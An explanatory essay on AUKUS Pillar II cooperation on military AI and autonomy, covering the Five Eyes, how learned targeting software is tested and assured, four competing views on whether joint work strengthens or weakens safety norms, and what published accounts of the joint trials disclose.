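# Military AI cooperation under AUKUS and its effect on safety norms

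## AUKUS, the Five Eyes and the basics of testing military AI

AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its best-known project is a plan to equip the Australian navy with nuclear-powered submarines, but the three countries also use it to develop other military technology together, including artificial intelligence (AI) and uncrewed vehicles. They also share intelligence through an older and larger partnership called the Five Eyes. Analysts disagree about how this closeness affects the safety of military AI. It could spread careful testing and human control from one ally to the others, mainly put autonomous systems into service sooner, or do some of both.

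### The two pillars of AUKUS

US President Joe Biden and the prime ministers of Australia and the United Kingdom, Scott Morrison and Boris Johnson, announced AUKUS on 15 September 2021. *Joint Statement by President Biden, Prime Minister Scott Morrison of Australia* (Biden, Morrison and Johnson, 2021) made submarines the first initiative and allowed 18 months to work out how to deliver them. The leaders also promised joint work on cyber capabilities, AI, quantum technologies and undersea systems, but set no timetable for it.

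The submarine programme is now Pillar I. The boats will have nuclear reactors but no nuclear weapons. Australia plans to buy three American submarines, starting in the early 2030s, and then build a new model based on a British design, according to *Chapter 4* of an Australian parliamentary committee's review of the defence department's annual report.

Pillar II covers a range of advanced technologies rather than a single product. In April 2022 the three governments widened its scope from four areas to eight, listed in the White House's *Implementation of the Australia – United Kingdom – United States Partnership* (2022). Six are technologies: undersea systems, quantum technology, AI and autonomy, advanced cyber, electronic warfare, and hypersonic weapons together with defences against them. The other two, innovation and information sharing, are meant to support those six. Each area has a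 working group of officials from the three countries. The Australian Department of Defence says Pillar II's mission is to speed up the development and delivery of such capabilities, "with a particular focus on near-term warfighting objectives". In May 2026 the partners announced its first "signature project", which will supply equipment for uncrewed undersea vehicles (UUVs).

A working group's day-to-day activity is harder to establish. *AUKUS Pillar 2 (Advanced Capabilities)* (Nicastro, 2024), a briefing for the US Congress, lists the forms the cooperation may take: exchanges of controlled technical information and staff, joint research and testing, and joint production or purchasing. Nicastro adds that much of the activity may be classified, which limits what anyone outside the three governments can check.

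The AI and Autonomy Working Group had about 70 people in 2023, Brookes reported in *AUKUS Pillar II* after the group's first trial. According to the White House, the group's purpose is to improve "the speed and precision of decision-making processes" and to defend against enemies who use AI. The White House also said its early work aimed to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems and make them more resilient in contested conditions. Those two aims can conflict, since work on resilience takes time. The group's main public activity is a series of joint trials, Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies (RAAIT), in which the partners put AI models on each other's drones and vehicles.

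Each country still decides for itself what to buy and approve, so a successful trial does not by itself put anything into service. RAND Australia, a research institute, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the partners had no working mechanism for choosing and funding shared priorities, even within AI, and that organisations in each country were pursuing national requirements.

Since September 2025, the US Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name under an executive order cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The joint statement in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting* (2025) uses the matching title "U.S. Secretary of War" for Pete Hegseth.

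### The Five Eyes

The Five Eyes consists of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began with signals intelligence, which is information gathered by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. Britain and the United States signed the founding agreement, now known as UKUSA, in March 1946. Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010) from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. The partners agreed to exchange material such as intercepted traffic, broken codes and translations. The name comes from a marking that restricted secret documents to the eyes of the five countries.

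The governments kept the agreement secret from the public until 2005, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Intelligence partnerships* (2022). The Directorate is Australia's member agency, and its counterparts are the NSA, Britain's GCHQ, Canada's CSE and New Zealand's GCSB. The five governments now cooperate on much more than intercepted messages. *How we work with others*, a public account by Australia's National Intelligence Community, lists counter-terrorism, weapons proliferation, cyber threats and regional challenges among the areas they work on together.

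Canada and New Zealand belong to the Five Eyes but not to AUKUS. In September 2024, the AUKUS defence ministers said they were consulting both countries, along with South Korea, about possible work under Pillar II. The Five Eyes exists to share intelligence, while AUKUS exists to develop military equipment that its three members' armed forces can use together.

The Five Eyes rests on a written agreement that was secret for most of its existence. AUKUS began as a public announcement, and the partners then negotiated treaties where needed, chiefly for the transfer of nuclear propulsion technology. The AUKUS agreements that the Parliament of Australia's committee describes all concern the submarines. The committee calls Pillar II an "open-ended, multilateral arrangement". National laws still apply to Pillar II, including export controls and each country's rules for testing weapons, but the founding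 announcement created no joint authority to approve or reject weapons.

AUKUS and the Five Eyes are connected in practice. AI models need data, and some of the most useful military data comes from surveillance. Nicastro notes that some experts see the Five Eyes as a model for sharing information within AUKUS, or as an additional channel for doing so.

### What the software does, and who decides

US law defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" to meet goals that people have set. Most of the military systems discussed here use machine learning, in which developers train a model on examples instead of writing rules for it.

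One example is the P-8A, a patrol aircraft that hunts submarines. Its crew drops sonobuoys, floating devices that listen underwater and radio the sound to the aircraft. A submarine may add only a faint, irregular sound to the noise of engines, waves and whales. Traditionally, trained operators watch displays of this sound for patterns. A machine-learning model can take over part of the search. Developers give it recordings labelled, for example, "submarine", "fishing boat" or "nothing of interest", and it learns to label new sounds the same way. In July 2025 the AUKUS partners used jointly developed algorithms on an Australian P-8A for the first time, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*. The department reports that the software lets forces find and identify submarines faster than human operators could alone. A similar model on a drone might pick out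 ships in camera footage.

Software of this kind is decision support. It produces an alert, a label or a recommendation, and a person decides what to do next.

The Pentagon defines autonomy in weapons by the role of the human operator, not the sophistication of the technology, according to the Congressional Research Service. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the target or a specific group of targets, and the weapon may then carry out the attack itself. If the P-8A's crew decides that a contact is an enemy submarine and drops a torpedo that homes in on it, the torpedo is semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An armed UUV that patrolled a strait for a week and attacked whatever its software classified as an enemy submarine would be autonomous. If the weapon is human-supervised, an operator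 can watch its engagements and halt them, but this requires a working communications link, which is hard to maintain underwater because radio travels badly through seawater.

No international body has an agreed definition, so other governments may draw these lines elsewhere. Whichever definition one uses, a vehicle is not an autonomous weapon system just because it steers itself. An unarmed UUV that maps the seabed on its own, for example, selects no targets. Decision support, meanwhile, can considerably influence the use of force even when a person formally decides. An operator with ten seconds to accept or reject a recommendation has less control than one with ten minutes and the raw recording to listen to. The same recognition software that advises a crew on the P-8A could also choose the target aboard an armed UUV, which would move it from one category to another.

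### Testing and assurance

Armed forces use test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) to find out whether a system does what it should. Testers run the system and record what happens, and evaluators judge the results against what the force needs. Verification means checking whether the system meets its specification, while validation means checking whether it serves its purpose with real users in real conditions.

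A system can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose a specification requires submarine-detection software to catch 95% of submarine sounds and to raise a false alarm on at most 1% of other sounds, and the software achieves exactly that. Suppose too that only one sound in a thousand at sea comes from a submarine. In 100,000 sounds there will be 100 from submarines, of which the software catches 95. It will also raise 999 false alarms. More than nine alerts in ten are then wrong, and operators may well start to ignore them. The software meets its specification and is still not much use. (The figures are made up, but rare targets cause this problem for any detector.)

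TEVV produces the evidence for assurance. Assurance is evidence and argument that a system is safe, reliable and lawful enough for a stated use, and the stated use matters a great deal. Evidence that the software helps an aircrew who check every alert is little help in deciding whether it should guide an armed UUV. Good performance in the cold North Atlantic also does not show how well it will work in warm, shallow water north of Australia.

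All complex software is hard to test, but learned software is harder in some ways. When a programmer writes a rule that a torpedo must not arm within 500 metres of the ship that launched it, a reviewer can read the rule and a tester can try 499 metres and 501. A model trained to recognise submarines by sound has no such line of code defining a submarine. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, often millions, until the model's outputs match the labels in the examples. Engineers can inspect these numbers but mostly cannot tell from them how the model will classify a new sound.

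The model's behaviour therefore depends on the training data, including features nobody meant it to use. If most of the submarine recordings came from one naval range, the model may be responding partly to that range's background noise. It would still score well on test recordings from the same range, so those tests would not expose the fault.

Conditions also change after the test. Temperature, salinity and depth affect how sound travels through water, and new kinds of ship come into use. A test measures performance under particular conditions, and with learned software it is often unclear how much those conditions can change before the result no longer holds.

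In war, an enemy will also try to make the system fail. A submarine's captain can slow down or release a decoy that imitates the submarine's sound, and an enemy might jam the data link or tamper with training data. The allies have built some of this into their joint work. They used one AUKUS trial in Australia to look for and fix weaknesses in robotic vehicles and their sensors, according to the UK Government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*. But testers can only imitate the tricks they know of or can think up, and a real opponent will look for others.

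Retraining a model on new data can fix one error and introduce another elsewhere, because the same parameters produce all of its answers. Each update therefore weakens some of the evidence from earlier tests. Yet quick retraining is one of the technology's main attractions, since it lets a force respond to a new decoy or type of ship. The UK Government reports that in one joint trial, an AUKUS team retrained AI models and deployed them onto the drones taking part. According to the Congressional Research Service, Pentagon policy requires new testing when machine learning changes how a weapon operates.

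To conclude with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers who rely on trials alone need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. (If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean trials would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%.) Those trials also have to resemble the intended use. Few navies can run 3,000 realistic submarine hunts, let alone repeat them each time the system is retrained. Simulation can supply enough trials, but the results are reliable only to the extent that the simulated ocean matches the real one. Pooling trials and data among allies could plausibly help, provided that the allies test the same version of the software for much the same use.

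### What a safety norm is, and how one could spread

A safety norm is a shared expectation about how military AI should be tested, supervised and used, whether or not it is law. Suppose three navies all retest a model after each retraining, and then one of them stops. If the other two ask it to explain why, retesting was probably a norm and not just something all three happened to do.

Allies could pass such an expectation to one another through shared practice. Engineers and operators who run trials together see how their counterparts choose test conditions, record failures and decide when to stop a trial, and they may adopt those methods at home. This influence is plausible but hard to document because it leaves few public traces, especially when the trials are classified.

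Shared rules are easier to trace. Allies can adopt a common standard, or one government can write another's requirement into its own regulations. The UK Government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) promises shared standards and common control systems for the signature project's undersea equipment and presents them as a means to interoperability, the ability of the three forces to exchange data and use their systems together. But a standard that lets a British sensor fit an American vehicle may not specify how thoroughly anyone must test the sensor's software.

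Governments can also make public commitments, as all three AUKUS governments did when they endorsed the 2023 US-led Political Declaration on military AI. Legislators and allies can cite such a declaration when a government falls short, even if no court or inspector can enforce it.

Looser standards could spread through any of these routes as easily as stricter ones. If the United States shortens its testing, British and Australian engineers may learn the shorter version at the next joint trial.

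## Four views of what the cooperation does to safety

The three governments present Pillar II as a way to get trustworthy AI to their forces quickly. People who have run, studied or campaigned against it disagree about how much trust and speed it adds, and their arguments support four views of its effect on safety. Some hold more than one of these views. Others wrote about delay or national sovereignty and drew no conclusion about safety, though their arguments imply one.

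### Cooperation spreads careful testing

One view is that self-interest gives militaries a reason to make their weapons safe. "A weapon system that isn't safe, that isn't predictable, doesn't work," Michael Horowitz said in January 2024. Horowitz, a political scientist, was then a Pentagon official whose office handled policy on both military autonomy and AUKUS. In *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), the transcript of a public interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank, he argued that nobody wants American weapons to work more than the Pentagon does, and that nobody should field a system its commanders do not trust. He defended Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, on the same grounds. The directive requires very senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, unless it falls into an exempt category.

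Horowitz was talking about Americans using American weapons. The same problem is worse for allies, because they must rely on systems they did not build. Commodore Rachel Singleton, the British lead of the AI and Autonomy Working Group, expects service personnel from each nation to use capabilities developed across all three, according to the UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*.

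The joint algorithm that Horowitz described is meant to let each country's P-8s use the others' sonobuoys. A British crew might get an alert from software that learned mostly from American recordings. Before anyone drops a torpedo, British commanders will want to know how often such alerts are wrong in the waters where the crew is flying. If the American testers have results from only one naval range, asking will reveal that a test is missing, and somebody will have to run it.

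Some academic work supports this reasoning, though it focuses more on what can go wrong. Lin-Greenberg, in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), points out that even close allies differ in how far they trust AI, and that commanders may hesitate to act on the output of a system nobody can fully explain. Sharing data gives allies another reason to care how the others work, because flawed or sabotaged data from one country can affect systems across the alliance, and an enemy will look for the member that guards its data least well. Lin-Greenberg recommends formal agreements and common standards, which is roughly what optimists expect AUKUS to produce.

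The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024) quotes defence research officials from all three countries, who present the joint trials as a way to find and fix weaknesses. Kimberly Sablon of the Pentagon spoke of "rigorous red teaming", which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Shane Canney of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group said that seeing how vehicles react under attack helps engineers improve them. Guy Powell of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) told the UK Government that the partners need to know how robust the systems are when someone attacks them. In that trial, Australian scientists attacked British and American vehicles, and because they had not built the vehicles, they had less reason to go easy on them.

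One view is that common tests should lead to common rules. Devitt and Copeland (2021), in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, thought AUKUS was likely to bring "aligned AI governance structures and interoperability policies". In March 2024, a Pentagon official told a panel that the next task was to turn shared principles into benchmarks, tests and metrics so that governments could show they were following the principles (Breaking Defense, 2024).

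This argument is weakest in its use of the word "work". An armed force has strong reason to look for faults that lose battles or kill its own people, but less reason to look for those that mostly harm others, such as a tendency to mistake fishing boats for naval vessels. Allies can also come to trust a system only because they trust the country that made it or because refusing would be awkward.

### Cooperation mainly speeds deployment

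Critics of Pillar II tend to begin by arguing that politicians reward speed more than thorough testing. In April 2026 the House of Commons Defence Committee called for new capabilities to reach "the warfighter urgently" if Pillar II is to succeed. Few politicians complain when a joint trial finds too few faults. An official who holds back a promising drone because of a worrying test result must explain the delay, but nobody sees the accident it may have prevented.

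Cooperation also lets governments work faster. The partners can pool scientists, money and test ranges, and according to a statement Dstl published in December 2023, together they could move "at a pace that would not be possible individually". Horowitz welcomed a change in American law that opened the way to defence trade with Australia and Britain without individual export licences. Officials count such changes as achievements of AUKUS, and by their own standards they are right.

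When testers ask for more time, others can always answer that China will not wait. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned against this reasoning in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He said it is risky to tell people they will lose to China unless they field systems "as fast as possible", because they will then discover in battle that the systems do not work as intended. The appeal to China still has serious advocates. The United States Studies Centre's *Impact and effort* (2026), for instance, proposes an AUKUS version of Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of cheap drones, to offset China's advantage in numbers.

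A similar argument applies to ethical limits. Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review warned that the country's competitors "are unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards". UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, reported on a parliamentary roundtable about the review. The chair, Labour MP Markus Campbell-Savours, complained that Britain expects to use autonomous weapons but has not fully engaged with their legal and ethical risks.

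Several critics think the rules already lag behind the technology. In *AUKUS is already trialling autonomous weapons systems* (2023), Jeremy Moses and Sian Troath of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand asked where their own government's policy was. Matilda Byrne, who teaches at RMIT University and coordinates Australia's Stop Killer Robots campaign, objects that the partners run joint projects "in an unregulated environment", with differing interpretations of the laws of war. In *Red Lines & AI Warfare* (2026), Byrne argues that Australia's framework for controlling weapons does not require human control in their design and use, and the defence department has yet to formally adopt an ethics checklist written for it. Digital Rights Watch's *Submission to AUKUS Inquiry* (2026) argues that Australia should not advance autonomous weapons without a clear plan for meeting its legal obligations.

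Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, gives the more technical version in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*. The signature project's modular design lets engineers replace an undersea vehicle's AI components separately from the rest, and Mako warns that developers may update those components faster than testers can validate them. The three countries also certify autonomous systems differently, and their methods are less developed for maritime systems than for aviation.

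These critics want different things. Byrne wants a treaty with prohibitions, Shanahan wants better testing of weapons that the United States will build anyway, and Mako praises the signature project's military purpose. Their shared claim about speed is harder to establish than it looks, because a system that arrives a year early may be just as safe if the partners saved the year by dividing up the tests or skipping paperwork unrelated to safety. Critics need a case in which the partners cut back testing to meet the timetable. To blame AUKUS for it, they also have to show that the same thing would not have happened under national programmes, since the governments running those have the same fear of China.

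### Pillar II is too thin to do much of either

Both of those arguments assume that Pillar II changes what armed forces buy and use, but many people who follow it closely doubt that it has. Sir Stephen Lovegrove, the British prime minister's special representative on AUKUS, told the House of Commons Defence Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025) that the technologies named in 2021 were "relatively immature ideas at the time" and that Pillar II later had too many ideas to resource properly. He had recommended concentrating on far fewer. By November 2025 officials had cut the list to about four areas, which he could not name because they were classified. The Americans had not yet agreed to them. Companies were frustrated that so few projects had emerged. Lovegrove mentioned sonobuoys as the most notable exception.

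Funding and responsibility for Pillar II are just as vague. The Parliament of Australia's committee found that Australia's investment plan for the decade to 2033–34 does not specify how much the government will spend on it. British officials conceded to MPs that its governance needed firmer deliverables and better measures of progress, according to the UK Defence Journal. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, accepted that Pillar II lacked the clarity of the submarine programme but attributed this to the complexity of new technology. The MPs replied that the programme was too diffuse for anyone to be held to account. In its April 2026 report, the House of Commons Defence Committee wrote of a "disappointing start".

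The sceptics' main argument is that trials may not lead to usable weapons. Each country buys its own equipment, so after a trial its armed forces still have to find the money, sign a contract and train people. In the Australian Strategic Policy Institute policy brief *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), Bryce Barros warns that unless trial results feed into those decisions, Pillar II may produce activity without reliably producing usable equipment.

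None of these people was mainly discussing safety, and most of them want Pillar II to deliver more. But if trials rarely lead to programmes, even rigorous tests screen few weapons that anyone will use, and Pillar II cannot have brought many weapons into service early either.

The argument is strongest for the years before the signature project, whose first deliveries should come from 2027. The same British officials told MPs that informal collaboration between project teams was often ahead of the formal structures, so habits may spread even without a programme. The sceptics' complaint may also help to bring about what the critics of speed fear, since the obvious remedy for a programme with few results is to field something soon.

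### Cooperation transmits the strongest partner's standard

A fourth view is that the effect of AUKUS on safety depends on Washington. The United States has by far the largest armed forces of the three and supplies much of the technology. Lin-Greenberg describes how alliances can divide into AI "haves" and "have-nots", with the better-equipped members taking on more of the work. Neither Australia nor Britain can match American spending, though they are hardly have-nots. Byrne argues that AUKUS increases Australia's reliance on Washington, and cites Ghost Shark, a large Australian undersea vehicle made by the American company Anduril. Digital Rights Watch's *Questions to be answered on AUKUS Pillar II* (2026) likewise objects that the agreement will lock Australia into US technology.

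Dependence of this kind can spread American testing standards to Australia along with the equipment, without anyone in Washington having to ask Australia to change its rules. Suppose the United States stops retesting a shared model after every update. An Australian force using the same model can accept the update on American evidence, pay for its own tests and run an older version in the meantime, or refuse the update and risk losing compatibility. Accepting is cheapest. If the United States instead added a demanding new test, Australia would get the benefit just as cheaply.

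American policy can also influence allies who share no software with the United States. When the Biden administration directed the Pentagon and other security agencies in late 2024 to adopt AI faster, The Japan Times (2024) judged that the guidance was bound to affect allies, some of whom were already struggling to keep up. Diplomacy may have a similar effect. The United States declined to endorse the outcome of the 2026 REAIM summit. Horowitz, who had left government, and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University argued afterward in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that countries unsure of their standing with Washington find it hard to sign principles it might oppose.

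Horowitz, who had explained in 2024 why armed forces want weapons they can trust, later worried about a world in which the United States had stepped back. The two positions are consistent, but together they suggest that self-interest does not guarantee international cooperation on safety.

Influence can run in both directions. Horowitz and Kahn urge middle powers to lead the REAIM process, since middle powers created it. Mako thinks Australian companies could gain leverage over the design of shared systems by doing more of the testing and assurance. All three AUKUS governments reject a new treaty on autonomous weapons, as Byrne notes. Their agreement is not necessarily evidence of influence, because governments with similar interests can reach the same position independently.

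### Where the views agree and where they part

Careful testing and faster deployment are compatible, and officials aim for both. *AUKUS* (Pollard, 2026), a written answer to Parliament, listed faster joint development and more dependable systems among the aims of the agreement behind the RAAIT trials. A good test can save time by removing doubts that would otherwise delay a decision. Sablon told Fox News that the partners had collected data, trained AI systems, tested them and adapted to unexpected threats in under ten hours. An optimist will point out that this cycle included testing, though a critic will question how much testing is possible in that time.

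The four views predict different outcomes when a test result conflicts with a deadline. Suppose that two months before the delivery of an undersea payload, a trial in warm, shallow water shows that its software often mistakes merchant ships for submarines. If joint work spreads careful testing, the partner who found the fault should be able to insist on a fix, or at least on keeping the payload out of such waters. If speed dominates, the partners will deliver the payload on time and promise a later update. If the strongest partner sets the standard, the outcome will depend on what the Pentagon will accept. If Pillar II has as little substance as its sceptics believe, such conflicts will be rare because few projects will get as far as having a delivery date.

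The views can also be true of different periods. Pillar II may have been too limited to matter much before 2026 and may matter a good deal once deliveries begin. The claim that joint work itself raises standards is harder to reconcile with the claim that it passes on whatever Washington prefers. If the United States relaxed its rules, a successful objection by its allies' testers would support the first claim, while their acceptance of the change would support the second.

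Evidence could narrow the disagreement on seven points:

1. What do the joint trials test? Trials designed to make systems fail, with failures recorded and followed up, would support the optimists. Trials that mainly show equipment connecting and finding targets faster would support the critics of speed.

2. Has AUKUS brought autonomous systems into service sooner? An answer needs a system that forces actually use and a reasonable estimate of when they would have had it under national programmes alone.

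3. What does shared data do to testing? Recordings from more seas and more sensors could expose faults that one country's data would hide. They could also spread one country's errors, or let developers train models sooner without anyone testing them more.

4. Are the three countries' testing rules converging? Mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's test results in place of its own, would be a clear sign. It would still matter whether the common rule was closer to the strictest of the three or the loosest.

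5. When the United States changes its testing rules, do Australia and Britain follow? A similar change soon afterwards would be suggestive, and documents giving the American change as the reason would be much stronger evidence.

6. Do public commitments bind? Signatures alone tell us little. A government that delayed, altered or abandoned a system because of a commitment it had made would be real evidence that they do.

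7. Who answers for a shared system? Emma Lewell-Buck, a British MP, asked ministers who would be accountable if Pillar II failed to deliver, and Digital Rights Watch has asked what oversight Australians will have of shared military AI. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argues in Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026) that allied autonomy is moving faster than the rules on who may authorise a machine to act. Suppose a British vessel, running an American model retrained on Australian data, attacks the wrong ship. If each government can point to the other two, all three have less reason to pay for the test that would have found the fault.

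## What the joint AI trials tested

The AUKUS partners publicly described at least ten joint trials and exercises held between April 2023 and October 2026. They designed one, TORVICE, mainly to test how machines perform under attack. Most of the others showed that equipment from different countries could work together, or that software could help people find targets sooner. None of the official accounts discussed below contains an error rate, a count of failed missions or a test method that an outsider could repeat. The governments may well hold fuller reports, some of them classified.

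### Upavon and retraining in flight

The first trial took place in April 2023 at Upavon, an airfield in Wiltshire, England. More than 70 military staff, civilian officials and contractors took part, according to Seapower's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial*, which reprinted the British defence ministry's release. They flew a British drone, the Blue Bear Ghost, and an Australian one, the Boeing/Insitu CT220. The drones worked as a swarm to detect and track military targets in real time. The ground vehicles were a Challenger 2 tank, a Warrior armoured vehicle, a Viking robotic vehicle, a hired Abbot self-propelled gun and an OT-90, an armoured vehicle from the former Eastern Bloc. In the US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial*, officials said the aim was to move such technology rapidly "into responsible military use".

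The Australian Department of Defence (2023) announced several world firsts, including retraining AI models while the drones were flying and exchanging models between the three countries' aircraft. Hugh Jeffrey, the Australian deputy secretary who watched the trial, was impressed by how quickly the teams added new targets and passed the results to all three partners. The British ministry said the teams applied "test and evaluation processes" but did not describe them.

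Australian officials said the retraining took place "at the edge", which usually means on or near the device that uses the model rather than in a distant data centre. *Training Machine Learning models at the Edge* (2024), a survey of the technique, found that drones are by far the most prominent autonomous vehicles in which it is used. None of the three governments said whether the computers that did the retraining at Upavon were aboard the drones or on the airfield.

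Suppose a British team has a model that recognises Challenger 2 tanks and Warriors in drone video, and its commander now needs to find OT-90s too. To retrain the model and move it to an Australian drone, the allies would do roughly this:

1. The British team films OT-90s from different heights and angles. People go through the pictures, draw a box around each vehicle and label it.
2. Engineers continue training the existing model on the new pictures mixed with old ones. If they use only the new ones, the model tends to get worse at recognising tanks and Warriors.
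3. They run the new version on pictures they kept out of the training and compare its mistakes with those of the old version.
4. They compress the model so that it fits the small processor on a drone, often by storing its numbers less precisely.
5. The Australian team receives the file, converts it for its own drone's processor, and connects it to the camera and to the screen on which an operator sees the alerts.
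6. The Australians fly the drone over known vehicles before anyone relies on it.

Civilian engineers work in much the same order. *EdgeAI Drone for Autonomous Construction Site Demonstrator* (2025) describes a team that collected its own images, trained several models, compressed one and loaded it onto a small board so that a drone could monitor a building site. Allies can also keep their images private, train separately and exchange only the models. *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* (2019) suggests this for coalition partners who do not want to reveal how good their cameras are.

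A team in a hurry can skip the third and last steps and still get a working model into the air, but it will not know how well the model works. Besides checking that the model now finds OT-90s, the engineers have to test it again on tanks and Warriors and recount its false alarms, especially those caused by things that look like an OT-90. A model newly trained to detect OT-90s from above may misclassify a tracked excavator as one. Its confidence scores may also have shifted, so if operators have learned to trust any alert marked 80% or higher, those alerts may now be wrong more often than they expect.

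Moving the software to another country's drone can add errors. Compressing it may reduce its accuracy, and the Australian aircraft may fly higher or carry a lower-resolution camera, so that a vehicle covers fewer pixels than it did in the training images. If the software also converts each detection box into a map position, a mismatch in how the two drones record height or camera angle can place a correctly recognised tank in the wrong field. After several exchanges in an afternoon, someone also has to keep track of which version each drone is carrying.

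The partners may have done all of this at Upavon. If they did, it would be the best evidence from that trial that they were building careful habits together. It is odd that the three governments left it out when they said so much about speed.

### TORVICE

The next trial, Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment, took place in late 2023 at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia, according to US Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024). Unarmed British and American ground robots stood in for autonomous launchers and other uncrewed vehicles on long-range strike missions. While the robots drove, Australian scientists attacked them with electronic warfare and lasers and interfered with their navigation and timing signals.

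The Australian Department of Defence said the trial tested whether the vehicles could complete their missions and stay connected to their network. Both are easy to count. The UK Government wrote that the vehicles conducted "a large number of missions", including route reconnaissance. The testers must therefore know, roughly, how many missions the vehicles finished with and without interference, but the governments published neither a total nor a rate. If the vehicles completed 45 of 50 missions when left alone and 20 of 50 under jamming, for example, an outsider could learn a good deal from those figures about how fragile they were. A second pair of figures from a later trial would show whether the engineers had fixed anything.

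Of the events in the series, TORVICE best supports the claim that joint work spreads careful testing. People who had not built the machines tried to make them fail. But the attacks officials listed targeted communications links, sensors and navigation. They did not mention decoys, camouflage or tampered training data, the usual ways to fool a recognition model. A robot could do well at Cultana by reaching its firing position despite the jamming, but that would be little evidence of whether it could tell a military truck from a civilian one.

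### Project Convergence, Talisman Sabre and Salisbury Plain

The third trial was part of Project Convergence Capstone 4, a multinational experiment led by the US Army. It ran in February and March 2024, according to Janes' *AUKUS partners conduct AI-enabled UAV trials*. Several drones from each country flew in the same airspace while an AUKUS team retrained their models and loaded the new versions. The UK government described drones that let a human operator "locate, disable and destroy targets on the ground". The Australian Department of Defence (2024) said the strikes were simulated.

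British officials reported that the AI reduced the time needed to identify targets and that the technology had improved significantly since Upavon. They gave no figure for either improvement, so it is unclear whether the newer models made fewer mistakes, ran on more aircraft or simply took less time to retrain. The nearest thing to a public measurement from the AI trials is a measure of speed, Sablon's figure of under ten hours for a full cycle of training and testing.

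The American participants listed by the UK government are mostly Army, Air Force and Navy research and development bodies, along with the Pentagon's digital and AI office. The list does not include the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing independently of the armed services. The list may be incomplete, and such an office would probably get involved later, when a service is close to buying something. Still, the list suggests that the people judging the results at Capstone 4 were largely the people developing the technology.

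In July 2025 the partners took RAAIT to Exercise Talisman Sabre, at the Shoalwater Bay Training Area in Australia, for a harder task than following vehicles across an airfield. Uncrewed systems in the air, on land and at sea had to detect, disrupt and delay an amphibious landing while a military headquarters directed simulated strikes and reconnaissance, according to the Australian Department of Defence. The department wrote only that the trial had demonstrated the potential of AI and autonomy in future operations. It did not report the obvious result, which is how long the machines delayed the landing compared with a similar landing that they did not oppose. The exercise also included the first use of the joint submarine-detection software on an Australian P-8A.

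Soldiers had a larger part in the Army Warfighting Experiment on Salisbury Plain in March 2026. Australian, American and British troops programmed swarms of drones themselves, and the drones then identified targets in woodland autonomously, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026). Because identifying a target is different from attacking it, the experiment may not have involved anything the Pentagon would call an autonomous weapon system. The official summary lists interoperability as a central focus and describes a shared command hub through which the three countries exchanged sensor data in near real time. Woodland is a good place to look for a recognition model's errors, since branches hide parts of vehicles and shadows can resemble them, but it is unknown whether anyone counted those errors.

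### Maritime Big Play and RIMPAC

The partners test uncrewed naval systems in a separate series called Maritime Big Play. Its October 2024 exercise in Australia lasted three weeks, according to US Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Partners Complete Successful Tests of Autonomous and Networked Systems* (2024). Operators in the United States controlled vehicles near Jervis Bay, on Australia's east coast, and operators at Jervis Bay controlled vehicles off the American coast. In 2025 the series expanded to Poland and Portugal, and personnel in Australia operated a British undersea vehicle, Excalibur, in British waters.

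In late 2025 the partners began another exercise off eastern Australia. More than 200 people tested about 30 new systems, and this time the tests included the use of a weapon. An OWL-B, a flying munition that destroys itself when it attacks, struck a target at long range, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence tests cutting-edge autonomous capabilities during AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026). The department did not report how many OWL-Bs the operators launched, how many hit, or whether a person or software chose the aim point, all of which would matter for safety.

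The exercise appears to have tested the uncrewed systems as well as displayed them. Two companies brought electronic warfare equipment, which another participant could in principle have used against the systems. Major General Hugh Meggitt, who runs the Australian agency that pays for such projects, valued the chance to "rigorously test, validate and strengthen" them in realistic conditions. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar*, David Nockels, who leads Pillar II in Australia, told companies that the partners had worked with industry during the exercise to address vulnerabilities. So the testers found some faults and tried to fix them on the spot. Outsiders do not know what the faults were or whether anyone retested the systems afterwards.

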